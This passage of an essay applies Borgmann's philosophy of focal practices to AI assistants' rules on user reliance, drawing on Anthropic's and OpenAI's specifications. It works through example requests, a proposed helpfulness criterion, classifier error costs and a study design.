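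That post describes both kinds of help that Borgmann would have wanted to tell apart. A user who is dreading a conversation with their boss gets practice scenarios or a pep talk, and then has the conversation. A user who asks whether to break up with their boyfriend should get questions and a weighing of pros and cons instead of an answer. But OpenAI also lists booking a doctor's appointment, summarising an inbox and planning a birthday party among the jobs ChatGPT can now do without the user being in the app. Most people would be glad to hand over the first two. A birthday party is one of the occasions on which Borgmann expected people to engage with one another, although he might have accepted delegating a task like booking the hall.

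### A toast, a tax form and a translation

Applying these texts to particular requests takes some inference, because Anthropic illustrates acceptable reliance with computer code and OpenAI illustrates regret with an email.

If a man types "wedding toast for my sister" and the couple's names, Claude should write the toast, because neither of Anthropic's exceptions applies. He hasn't said that he wants to become a better speaker, and one toast is hardly evidence of unhealthy dependence. Attending to his final goals gives Claude a reason to do slightly more, because he presumably wants the guests to feel that the speech comes from him. It could point out that the toast has no story only he could tell and leave room for one, just as it should mention a second bug when fixing the first. If he says he doesn't have time, it should finish the toast.

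GPT would probably do much the same. Under the remark about harder choices, it could suggest that he write the ending himself, but it wouldn't have to. OpenAI has also added a default of following relevant social norms, but this gives little guidance here, because most guests expect a brother's speech to be more or less his own and also expect a few borrowed jokes.

A tax form is an easier case. Under both specifications, if a self-employed gardener asks for help with her return, the assistant should do as much of the work as it can. Claude should also tell her about a deduction she has missed, just as it should mention the second bug. In an OpenAI example about honesty, a user wants ChatGPT to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers, and ChatGPT may not invent a death in the family. By the same reasoning, it may not claim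 a deduction for a van the gardener doesn't own.

Filling in a tax form is not a good burden in Borgmann's sense, and someone who never learns to do it has probably lost little. But she needs to understand what she signs, since she will be liable for it. OpenAI's concern for people's ability to understand and choose supports giving her a short explanation of the main figures, which she can skip if she has an accountant.

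The translation is the hardest of the three, because the assistant can infer so little from the request alone. A student might paste twelve lines of Ovid and ask for them in English, but so might a museum visitor who found them on a wall panel. If the student has said that she is trying to learn Latin, Anthropic's exception for people who want to improve their abilities applies, and Claude should help her work through the lines. If the text begins "Exercise 4, due Monday", Claude can reasonably infer that the user is a student. It can be much less confident that she would, on reflection, want to do the exercise herself, because she may be dropping Latin in a week to concentrate on chemistry.

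The sweets example suggests how GPT should act if she had told it in September to make her try every passage first. If she asked for a finished translation on a Sunday night, it would ask once whether she wanted to make an exception, then translate if she said yes. If she pasted in a letter from a landlord in Rome, it would translate it without asking. Without the September instruction, GPT might still remember that she is taking Latin, but it couldn't secretly give her a worse translation to make her work. Clubic reports that OpenAI doesn't want ChatGPT to use what it knows about users to steer its answers without their knowledge, so GPT would have to be open about anything it held back for her benefit.

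### Modes for studying

Companies have provided for students separately by adding learning modes. OpenAI introduced study mode in ChatGPT in July 2025. Google added Guided Learning to its Gemini assistant in early August, and Anthropic soon afterwards gave all Claude users a learning style it had first made for universities. In these modes, the assistant tends to guide the student through a problem one step at a time with questions and hints, holding back the complete solution while the student works towards it.

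Students have to choose study mode. In ChatGPT they could also turn it off halfway through a problem and ask again for what the assistant had withheld. The pupils in the Turkish trial had no such choice. Students who turn on a study mode unprompted would probably have practised anyway, like the competitors on Codeforces, and everyone else still gets the ordinary default.

Someone other than the student could make the choice. Anthropic lets operators, the businesses and individuals that build products on Claude, restrict Claude's default behavior and stop users from changing it. A school could presumably use this to offer a Latin tutor that never gives a translation. OpenAI likewise lets developers direct the model in their own applications within its limits, and lets users direct it within the limits developers set. The clauses on reliance can therefore have quite different results depending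 on who built the product. An email company, for example, has little reason to make its customers write more slowly.

These modes are also for school subjects. A man writing a toast is unlikely to think of himself as studying, so he would have to work out that the questions he needs are in a mode meant for people preparing for exams.

### Reliance that a person would endorse

Anthropic and OpenAI both appeal to what a person would think on reflection. Under Anthropic's clause, a person's reliance on an assistant for an activity is acceptable if they would approve of that reliance after informed consideration. OpenAI has no equally concise test, but Mowshowitz summarises its text as telling GPT to check when it expects that someone might not endorse their own request on reflection.

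This already differs from satisfying stated preferences. Anthropic's clause covers a person's whole relationship with an assistant, which can last for years, rather than a single answer. It also treats a thumbs-up as only evidence, since the man can love the toast and still come to wish he hadn't got into the habit. Stated preferences can also need correcting in the other direction. Someone with a newborn who guiltily says he ought to write something himself may be right to hand it over.

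Neither company lets the model override a person's wishes based on its guess about what they would want on reflection. Claude can voice a concern but should respect the user's decisions about their own life, and GPT can raise a consideration but not decide for the user. Both companies treat the assistant roughly as an adviser, in keeping with the role-based norms that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* proposes wording for specifications that makes this role explicit, describing the assistant as a thoughtful and caring adviser, "not a decision-maker". Forethought adds that the assistant has to balance raising considerations against the risk of being annoying or pushing an agenda.

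Under this standard, the person decides whether writing toasts or translating Ovid is worth doing, which was the question that mattered most to Borgmann. That is deliberate, since Anthropic says it doesn't want Claude to impose its own idea of what is good for different people. The practical weakness is that somebody has to do the reflecting. The man on Thursday night isn't thinking about his relation to speech-writing, so Claude has to guess what he would think, and the safest guess about any single request is that he endorses it. He may well endorse each of the next forty too. An assistant that doesn't remember earlier conversations has only the current request to go on, so it can't detect the habit.

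Memory could help with this. OpenAI's new section on context explains how GPT should use earlier conversations to understand a person's intentions, and a model that remembered forty speeches could ask the man whether he was happy with the arrangement. Many people would find that question intrusive from a program they use to save time.

Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) give a stronger reason for caution in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*. They write about people who have long or personal conversations with AI systems, whom institutions often treat as naive or deluded. They argue that this reverses the normal presumption that adults are competent to interpret their own experience, and that any protest is then taken as further evidence of the problem. Their example is OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in 2026, which they say affected an estimated 800,000 users. When people said they had lost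 something important to them, others described their reaction as dangerous dependency. Bye and Kuhlmann think this treatment does the most harm to neurodivergent people and others whose ways of thinking institutions already distrust.

A developer could misuse an appeal to reflection in this way. If a man with severe dyslexia says he is happy for an assistant to write all his letters, a model could decide that he would think otherwise on reflection, and nothing he said would count as evidence against that. Bye and Kuhlmann accept that engineered attachment does harm and don't oppose all intervention, but they want anyone who overrides a person's account to give their reasons and stay open to correction. OpenAI's job-offer example meets that condition, because the user can see the assumption and correct it.

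### What companies write and what models do

Neither company claims that its models fully follow its specification. Anthropic says training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the October version and that it is exploring new ways of training them, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on testing models against their makers' specifications, cites the 2025 GPT-4o update as an example of the "significant gaps" that remain between specified and actual behavior.

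OpenAI has tested its models against an earlier version of the Model Spec and reports that its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance. In earlier generations, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, complied noticeably more often than other models. OpenAI lists improvements in following the right instructions, handling sensitive situations, honesty and general quality of work, but warns that some of the rise is expected because the Spec changed after it trained the older models. The list doesn't include helping people do more for themselves, so a model could score in the high 80s and still do students' translations for them.

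Forethought also informally checked the advice that frontier models give on decisions, and found that they raised the considerations it cared about less often than its author wanted. That check didn't cover reliance. The study of Claude users who regretted sending messages Claude had drafted is more relevant, but its conversations took place the month before Anthropic released the constitution, so it can't be used to tell whether the clause on reliance has changed anything.

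The clause is hard to test. A judge with a rubric can check from a transcript whether Claude invented a fact or ignored an instruction. But the transcript ends when the man copies the toast, so a researcher would have to ask him later whether, on reflection and with more information, he endorses having had it written for him.

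## A focal-practice criterion for helpfulness

Anthropic and OpenAI allow an assistant to point out that a person might rather do something himself, but they give it little guidance about when to do so. Borgmann's distinction between good and bad burdens could help, though he left few instructions for applying it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hickman called Borgmann's suggestions for reform "remarkably scant", and several critics, including Feenberg, found that they lacked constructive criteria.

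One possible criterion is that when someone asks an AI assistant for the product of an activity that matters in itself, the assistant should help them do the activity, unless they knowingly want only the product.

Borgmann never proposed a focal-practice criterion for helpfulness. This one is built from what he wrote about burdens, focal practices and equipment that mediates engagement. The University of Montana's bibliography lists a short essay of his from 1992, "The Moral Assessment of Technology", but it predates today's AI assistants by three decades. Researchers in human-computer interaction later took up the device paradigm as a reason to ask whether a useful product is also good for its user. A closer precedent is in *A Typology of Human-Technology Relations*, where Rosauer asks whether a chatbot that tells bedtime stories invites "a focal practice or consumption". He offers his typology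 as a description of experience, not as an ethical framework, so he doesn't turn the question into a standard for developers.

"An activity whose doing matters" covers focal practices such as the family meal, as well as one-time efforts such as a letter or a speech. The activity has to matter to the person who asks or to people close to him, not only to a philosopher. "Supporting the doing" can include a lot of help, since Borgmann approved of good shoes for runners.

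To meet the "knowingly" condition, the man with the toast needs only to have noticed that he is handing something over. He doesn't owe anyone a reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "economy" among the virtues that Borgmann thought a technological age needs. It is the ability to hold back amid abundance and judge what deserves one's attention and effort. The man exercises that judgement as much in deciding that the toast doesn't deserve his evening as in deciding that it does.

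### Three tests

An assistant needs some way to recognise focal practices. One test, which can be called the stand-in test, is whether an activity would still serve its purpose if someone else did the work. A gardener's tax return serves its purpose just as well if an accountant fills it in, but a brother's toast to his sister loses most of its purpose if a stranger decides what he thinks of her.

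Imitating the person doesn't help him meet the criterion. Rosauer describes personal language models, which companies train to respond on someone's behalf in that person's voice. Even if such a model got the brother's jokes and rhythms exactly right, the guests would not have heard from him.

The stand-in test alone picks out too many activities. Nobody can have a tooth pulled or sign a will for someone else, but neither is a practice that anyone wants to protect. An assistant therefore also needs a burden test for whether the effort involves skill, company or a connection to a place, or is only an obstacle. This test follows from Borgmann's definition of a thing as inseparable from its world and from people's engagement with it. Cooking for friends involves skill and company, and a hard run involves skill and a connection to a place, but waiting on hold for an insurer involves none of these.

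The burden test is also too broad by itself, because most work takes skill. Mending a boiler does, but most householders are glad to leave it to a technician. The criterion therefore applies only when delegating a task would defeat its purpose and the effort gives the person something worthwhile.

Once the criterion applies, the assistant has to check whether its help leaves the central part of the task to the person. This test comes from the experiments on learning. In writing a wedding toast, the central part is deciding what to say about the couple, while spelling and paragraph order are rarely central. But the central part depends on the person's purpose, which may not be clear from the request.

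Each of the tests can be met in part. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Borgmann thought that people's engagement with things can be "thickened and widened" by degrees, so an assistant does some good if it leaves a person a little more of an activity to do themselves.

### Six requests

The man who types "wedding toast for my sister" meets the conditions, because the guests want to hear from him and writing the toast himself might have led him to ask his mother for a story. But he did ask for a toast, so the assistant can write one, leave a marked gap for a story only he could tell, and offer in a sentence to help him find one. It doesn't know any true stories about his sister, so leaving the gap is also the honest choice. If he replies that he has no time, it should finish the toast without the story and wish him luck.

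A woman whose kitchen has flooded asks an assistant to write up her insurance claim from photographs and receipts. She would be just as pleased if a broker did it, so the assistant should write the whole claim and leave her to check the facts. Borgmann regretted that insurance replaced the obligations neighbours once had to one another after a flood, but filling in the form by hand would not bring those back. If a neighbour lent her a dehumidifier, she has more reason to write the thank-you note herself.

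A man who took up the fiddle at fifty sends a recording of a reel that people play on Fridays in his local pub, and asks for the notes. Nobody can learn the tune for him, and learning it would give him both skill and company. If he wants to join in this Friday, playing is the central part, and written notes will get him there sooner. If he wants to learn tunes by ear, listening is the central part, and he would do better with the recording slowed down and repeated two bars at a time. The assistant can't tell from his message which he wants, so it should ask him.

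A woman photographs a recipe card in her grandmother's handwriting. A stain covers one line, and the card gives the quantity of flour as "enough". The assistant should decipher the card and suggest a quantity. Borgmann counted a recipe as cultural information, which somebody still has to carry out, so this help leaves all the baking to the woman. The assistant could add, in one sentence, that her grandmother probably showed people at the table what "enough" meant, and that an aunt who baked with her grandmother may remember how the dough felt. The aunt's answer is likely to be better than the assistant's guess.

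The student who asks for a translation of twelve lines of Ovid headed "Exercise 4, due Monday" is a harder case. The exercise teaches a skill that nobody else can acquire for her, so the assistant should offer to work through the lines with her. If she replies that she is dropping Latin next week and wants only the English, the exception applies and the assistant should translate the lines. Her teacher would object, and Borgmann, who worried about pupils with nothing in their heads, might well have agreed with the teacher. But he also thought that obligation destroys a focal practice, and homework for a course she is leaving is close to pure obligation. The teacher has other grounds for complaint, such as honesty about whose work the student hands in, and a school can provide a tutor that never translates.

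The last case is the opposite. A woman wrote to her sister every Sunday for thirty years. Since a stroke, she has known what she wants to say but can produce only a few words at a time. She types "frost, dahlias gone, cross", and the assistant offers three ways to say it. She rejects two, changes "upset" back to "cross" in the third, and moves on to the next piece of news.

She does the central part herself, though by word count this is almost complete delegation. Without the assistant, there would probably be no letter. The assistant does for her roughly what skis do for a skier. If she is also working with a speech therapist, she may want to search for more of the words herself, and she can tell the assistant so.

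### How the results compare with other rules

A developer could adopt simpler rules than the focal-practice criterion. The assistant could do whatever the message asks, which is a stated-preference rule. It could follow Anthropic's standard and allow the reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Or it could protect people's abilities by leaving them the parts of the work that maintain their skills.

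| Request | Stated preference | Endorsement on reflection | Skill retention | Focal-practice criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | Write it | Write it, perhaps with room for his story | Write it, since one toast costs him little skill | Write it with a gap for his story |
| Insurance claim | Write it | Write it | Coach her through it, if the developer is strict | Write it |
| Fiddle tune | Write out the notes | Write out the notes, unless he wants to learn by ear | Slow the recording and let him find the notes | Ask which he wants |
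| Family recipe | Decipher the card | Decipher the card | Decipher the card | Decipher the card and mention the aunt |
| Translation | Translate | Translate, unless she seems to want to learn | Give hints only | Offer hints, then translate if she declines |
| Letter after a stroke | Write from her notes | Write from her notes | Have her find as many words as she can | Write from her notes and leave her the choices |

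The criterion changes five of the six replies that a stated-preference rule would give, but only by leaving a gap in a draft, asking a question, adding a sentence, offering hints or giving a choice of wordings. Anyone who insists on the finished product still gets it.

The focal-practice criterion differs more sharply from one based on skill retention. A professional speechwriter could let an assistant write the toast for her own sister's wedding without losing any skill, but it would matter as much as in the first case that the words were hers. The ability to do long division by hand fades without practice, yet hardly anyone would want an assistant to protect it. A strict rule about preserving skills might hurt both the fiddler and the woman with the stroke, because it would keep him out of the pub for another month and could end her Sunday letters.

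Endorsement on reflection is much harder to tell apart from the focal-practice criterion. If the man, fully informed, wants to hand over every toast for the rest of his life, an assistant should write them under either standard. The two differ when he hasn't thought about it. Under the endorsement standard, the assistant would usually assume that he approves and have no reason to raise the matter, whereas under the focal-practice criterion, the kind of activity is reason enough to mention it once.

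The criterion also accounts for other people more readily than a standard built on one person's endorsement, which includes them only if that person thinks of them. The aunt, the guests and the sister who gets the letter are part of what makes these activities worth doing. Even so, the criterion can fairly be called a supplement to Anthropic's standard, since it gives an assistant some idea of what an informed person would have wanted to hear before deciding.

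### The cost of guessing

The criterion assumes that an assistant can tell a brother's toast from the fortieth toast of a professional master of ceremonies. It will sometimes get this wrong. As an invented example, suppose that 50 of every 1,000 requests touch a focal practice, and that a classifier, a program that sorts requests, catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. The classifier would then correctly flag 40 requests and wrongly flag 95.

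The classifier catches 40 of the 50 and wrongly flags 95 of the other 950. Those rates look respectable, but only 40 of its 135 flags, about 30 per cent, are right, because the requests it looks for are rare.

How much this burdens users depends on what the assistant does with a flag. Suppose that 10 of the 40 people the classifier rightly flags welcome the suggestion, and the other 30 want the finished text anyway. Then only 10 of the 125 people flagged benefit. If the assistant adds a one-line offer that takes three seconds to read, the 125 people spend 375 seconds in total, or under 40 seconds for each person who benefits. If it withholds the finished text until users explain themselves, and that takes each of them two minutes, they spend 25 minutes for each person who benefits.

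Writing his own toast might well be worth 25 minutes to the brother, but other people would be worse off, including somebody with water on her kitchen floor.

Even with the less demanding version, someone who sends twenty requests a day would see two or three offers daily, most of them irrelevant, and would soon skip them as people skip cookie notices. A developer could make the classifier stricter, but it would then miss more cases where an offer is appropriate. The developer could instead use it only where focal requests are common.

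| Setting | Focal requests per 1,000 | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| General assistant with a stricter classifier, which catches half and wrongly flags 1% | 50 | 25 | about 10 | about 72% |
| Latin tutor that a school has chosen, with the original classifier | 900 | 720 | 10 | 99% |

With the stricter classifier, the same user would see an offer every day or two, and most of the offers would make sense.

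A general-purpose assistant can therefore apply the criterion only by making an offer, asking a question or leaving a gap in a draft. A better classifier wouldn't change this, because a person may always knowingly want only the product, and the assistant can learn that only by asking or being told. The Latin tutor can apply the criterion as a firm rule because the school has decided what the program is for. A user's standing instruction also allows a firm rule, as when one user told ChatGPT to question impulsive orders of sweets.

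### Who decides what matters

A critic of Borgmann will see even the offer as paternalistic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the complaint that he overlooks people whose idea of a good life includes watching television and enjoying their comforts. In *Three Schools of Thought on Freedom in Liberal, Technological Societies*, Waelbers and Briggle (2010) credit him with seeing that people can sometimes resist the rule of technology, but object that he "denies the pluralism of modern societies".

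Borgmann answered that neutrality is impossible. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought liberals claim to leave the question of the good life open while promoting one answer to it, a life of commodities that devices deliver. His criticism applies rather well to AI assistants. An assistant that hands over a finished toast doesn't leave the question open, because it makes one way of giving a toast almost effortless and doesn't mention the others.

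Borgmann also believed that people's surroundings influence what they do, whatever anyone intends. He called this the Churchill principle, after Winston Churchill's remark that we shape our buildings and afterwards they shape us. Antonsen and Lundestad (2019), in *Borgmann and the Non-Neutrality of Technology*, defend the principle by comparing it with findings in behavioural economics and with the "libertarian paternalism" of Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler. Sunstein and Thaler recommend arranging choices so that people tend to pick the better option but remain free to pick another, as when a canteen puts fruit at eye level. An offer beside a finished draft is a mild case of this, but withholding the draft would not be, because it takes an option away.

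Borgmann is right that there is no neutral default, but this supports his case less than he wanted, because a default that favours focal practices then needs a defence too. Robert-Jan Geerts supplied part of one in 2017. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that most people can benefit from a call to reflect on their choices and on the pattern of their days, unless they hold that well-being is purely subjective. His argument supports asking someone a question, but not making a decision on their behalf.

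Borgmann gave people's own verdicts more weight than his critics allow, at least when people have had time to form them. Achterhuis complained that Borgmann judged television by its effect on conversation, meals and reading, and ignored what viewers feel about it. Borgmann replied that Achterhuis never reports what they feel, and cited studies in which viewers had misgivings about their own viewing.

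But Borgmann was willing to go well beyond an offer in public life, and in *Power Failure* (2003) he argued for public funding and endorsement of religious celebrations. Citizens can vote out a council that funds a festival they oppose, but they cannot vote on a company's behaviour specification. A developer therefore has less standing than a town to promote one idea of a good life, and more reason only to suggest it.

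Borgmann's list of focal practices is a separate problem. Critics have called him "dangerously conservative" and noted that most of his examples are traditional, religious and Western. If a developer built his list into a product used worldwide, the assistant would prompt people about family dinners and playing the fiddle, and miss whatever they gather around instead. It would also add to the demands on people with no free evenings, so the privilege objection applies here too. The assistant does better to rely on what the person has mentioned, such as a sister, a grandmother's card or a Friday session. It cannot offer the personal testimony that Borgmann's deictic discourse requires, but it can remind people of what they have said they care about.

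### Engagement on demand

A developer who took the criterion seriously could still undermine it. Suppose a company measures whether people feel involved in what they write, and trains its assistant to raise the score. The assistant might learn to ask the man three questions about his sister, turn his answers into a finished toast, and congratulate him on it. After forty seconds' work, he would feel that he had written a speech. In the experiment with essays and ChatGPT, half of the chatbot users claimed full ownership of their essays, so the feeling is not hard to produce.

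Borgmann anticipated this in general terms. Rosauer quotes his warning that "when a subjective state becomes decisive", people start looking for machinery that produces the same state faster and more easily. Engagement would then be another commodity, like the exhilaration of the woman in the running simulator.

To guard against this, a developer can ask what the person will end up engaging with. Borgmann wrote that a skier's engagement is "finally with slopes, snow conditions, courses, turns". The fiddler's should be with a tune, an instrument and the other people in the pub. An assistant could offer him a simulated session in which the other players follow his tempo, never start a tune he doesn't know and are always ready to play another. This would demand skill, and he might love it. But he would be engaging with the assistant, and the Friday session, where the players won't slow down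 for him, would lose a fiddler.

The simulated session could be good practice for the real one, and it may be the best music of the week for a man who can't leave his house. It becomes a problem when it replaces a session someone could have gone to. In Rosauer's example of a parent and child inventing stories with a chatbot, the two keep each other company, and the chatbot is closer to a storybook.

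This gives the developer a rough rule that the assistant's offers should point people away from the assistant, towards the aunt, the tune or the sister, and should end when people take them up. A company that earns more when people stay in the conversation has a reason to break this rule, and it could easily replace a suggestion to ring one's mother with a suggestion to tell the assistant about her.

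### Writing it into a specification

Borgmann gives a reason not to add all this to a behaviour specification by listing engagement as a value, next to honesty and care. *Technology and the Inadequacy of Values Talk* (2019), a post on the blog The Frailest Thing, quotes his remark that devices, with their stable ends and endlessly variable means, are "congenial to values talk". If a specification names engagement as an end and leaves the means open, engineers will look for the easiest means, which may well be the forty-second toast.

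A developer would do better to describe a situation and a modest response. The clause could direct the assistant to do what people ask, with one addition. When someone asks for the product of something they may care about doing, such as a speech to family, a letter to a relative or a tune they are learning, the assistant should leave or offer them the part only they can supply, if this is little trouble for them. It should offer once, drop the subject if they decline, and never deliberately do worse work to make them try harder. People could turn off the offers or ask for stronger ones.

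The criterion would have to be taught mostly through examples, and these should come in pairs. The brother's toast could be paired with an events company's request for forty sample toasts, and the student's request about Ovid with a museum visitor's. Without the second example in each pair, a model might learn to suggest self-improvement to everyone, which is the kind of overgeneralisation that Anthropic says it fears narrow rules could cause.

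Where model judges score answers against a rubric, a toast with a gap for a story also needs only a small added criterion to win, because it is still a toast and keeps most of the other points. In the earlier hypothetical rubric, questions and an outline could beat the finished toast only if a new criterion was worth more than 7 points. Suppose instead that the developer adds a 1-point criterion for leaving room for the speaker's own story. If the toast with a gap meets all four original criteria, worth 9 points in total, it scores 10/10 and the seamless toast scores 9/10. If the judge takes off the point for length because of the gap, the two tie at 9/10, and the new criterion needs to be worth slightly more than 1 point for the toast with a gap to win.

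### Asking people later

A developer can find out whether people are glad of the offer, although no survey will show that speeches ought to matter to brothers. Borgmann complained that social scientists rarely ask the questions philosophers want them to, so philosophers have to work "by approximation and triangulation". A developer, however, can ask people those questions itself.

A study could recruit consenting people who ask for a personal speech or letter. It would randomly give half of them the assistant's ordinary reply and the other half a reply that leaves a gap for them to fill or offers to help them write it themselves. It would ask both groups on the day, a month later and a year later whether they would do it the same way again, and whether they wish they had done more of the work or less. The option of "less" matters because some people who accept the offer will decide that it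 wasted an evening. Borgmann thought regret was a more fitting response to technological life than outrage, mostly regret over what people never got round to doing, which a thumbs-up on a finished toast can't measure.

Such a study would have to be large. Suppose that 60 per cent of people who get the ordinary reply are glad a year later of how they did it, that a quarter of the other group take up the offer, and that taking it up raises the figure among them to 80 per cent. The figure for that whole group would then be only 65 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this 5-point difference at the usual significance level, the developer would need nearly 1,500 people in each group to still be answering after a year. A company with hundreds of millions of users could manage that far more easily than a university laboratory could.

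People also get used to what they have, so the two groups might end up equally content even if the offer made a difference. Measures other than contentment would help to detect one. The developer could check who writes the next speech unaided, ask the sister and a few guests what they remember, and have strangers compare people's first and second speeches without knowing which group they came from. This would suit Borgmann, who insisted that his case against technological society rested on excellence as well as happiness, and that excellence has an empirical side.

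The study should also attach the same offers to some requests that the criterion is meant to leave alone, such as insurance claims, at the rate at which a real classifier would wrongly flag them, and ask those users how irritating they found the offers. If after a year the people who received the offer are no gladder and no more likely to write the next speech themselves, and the people filing insurance claims are more annoyed, the developer should remove the clause.
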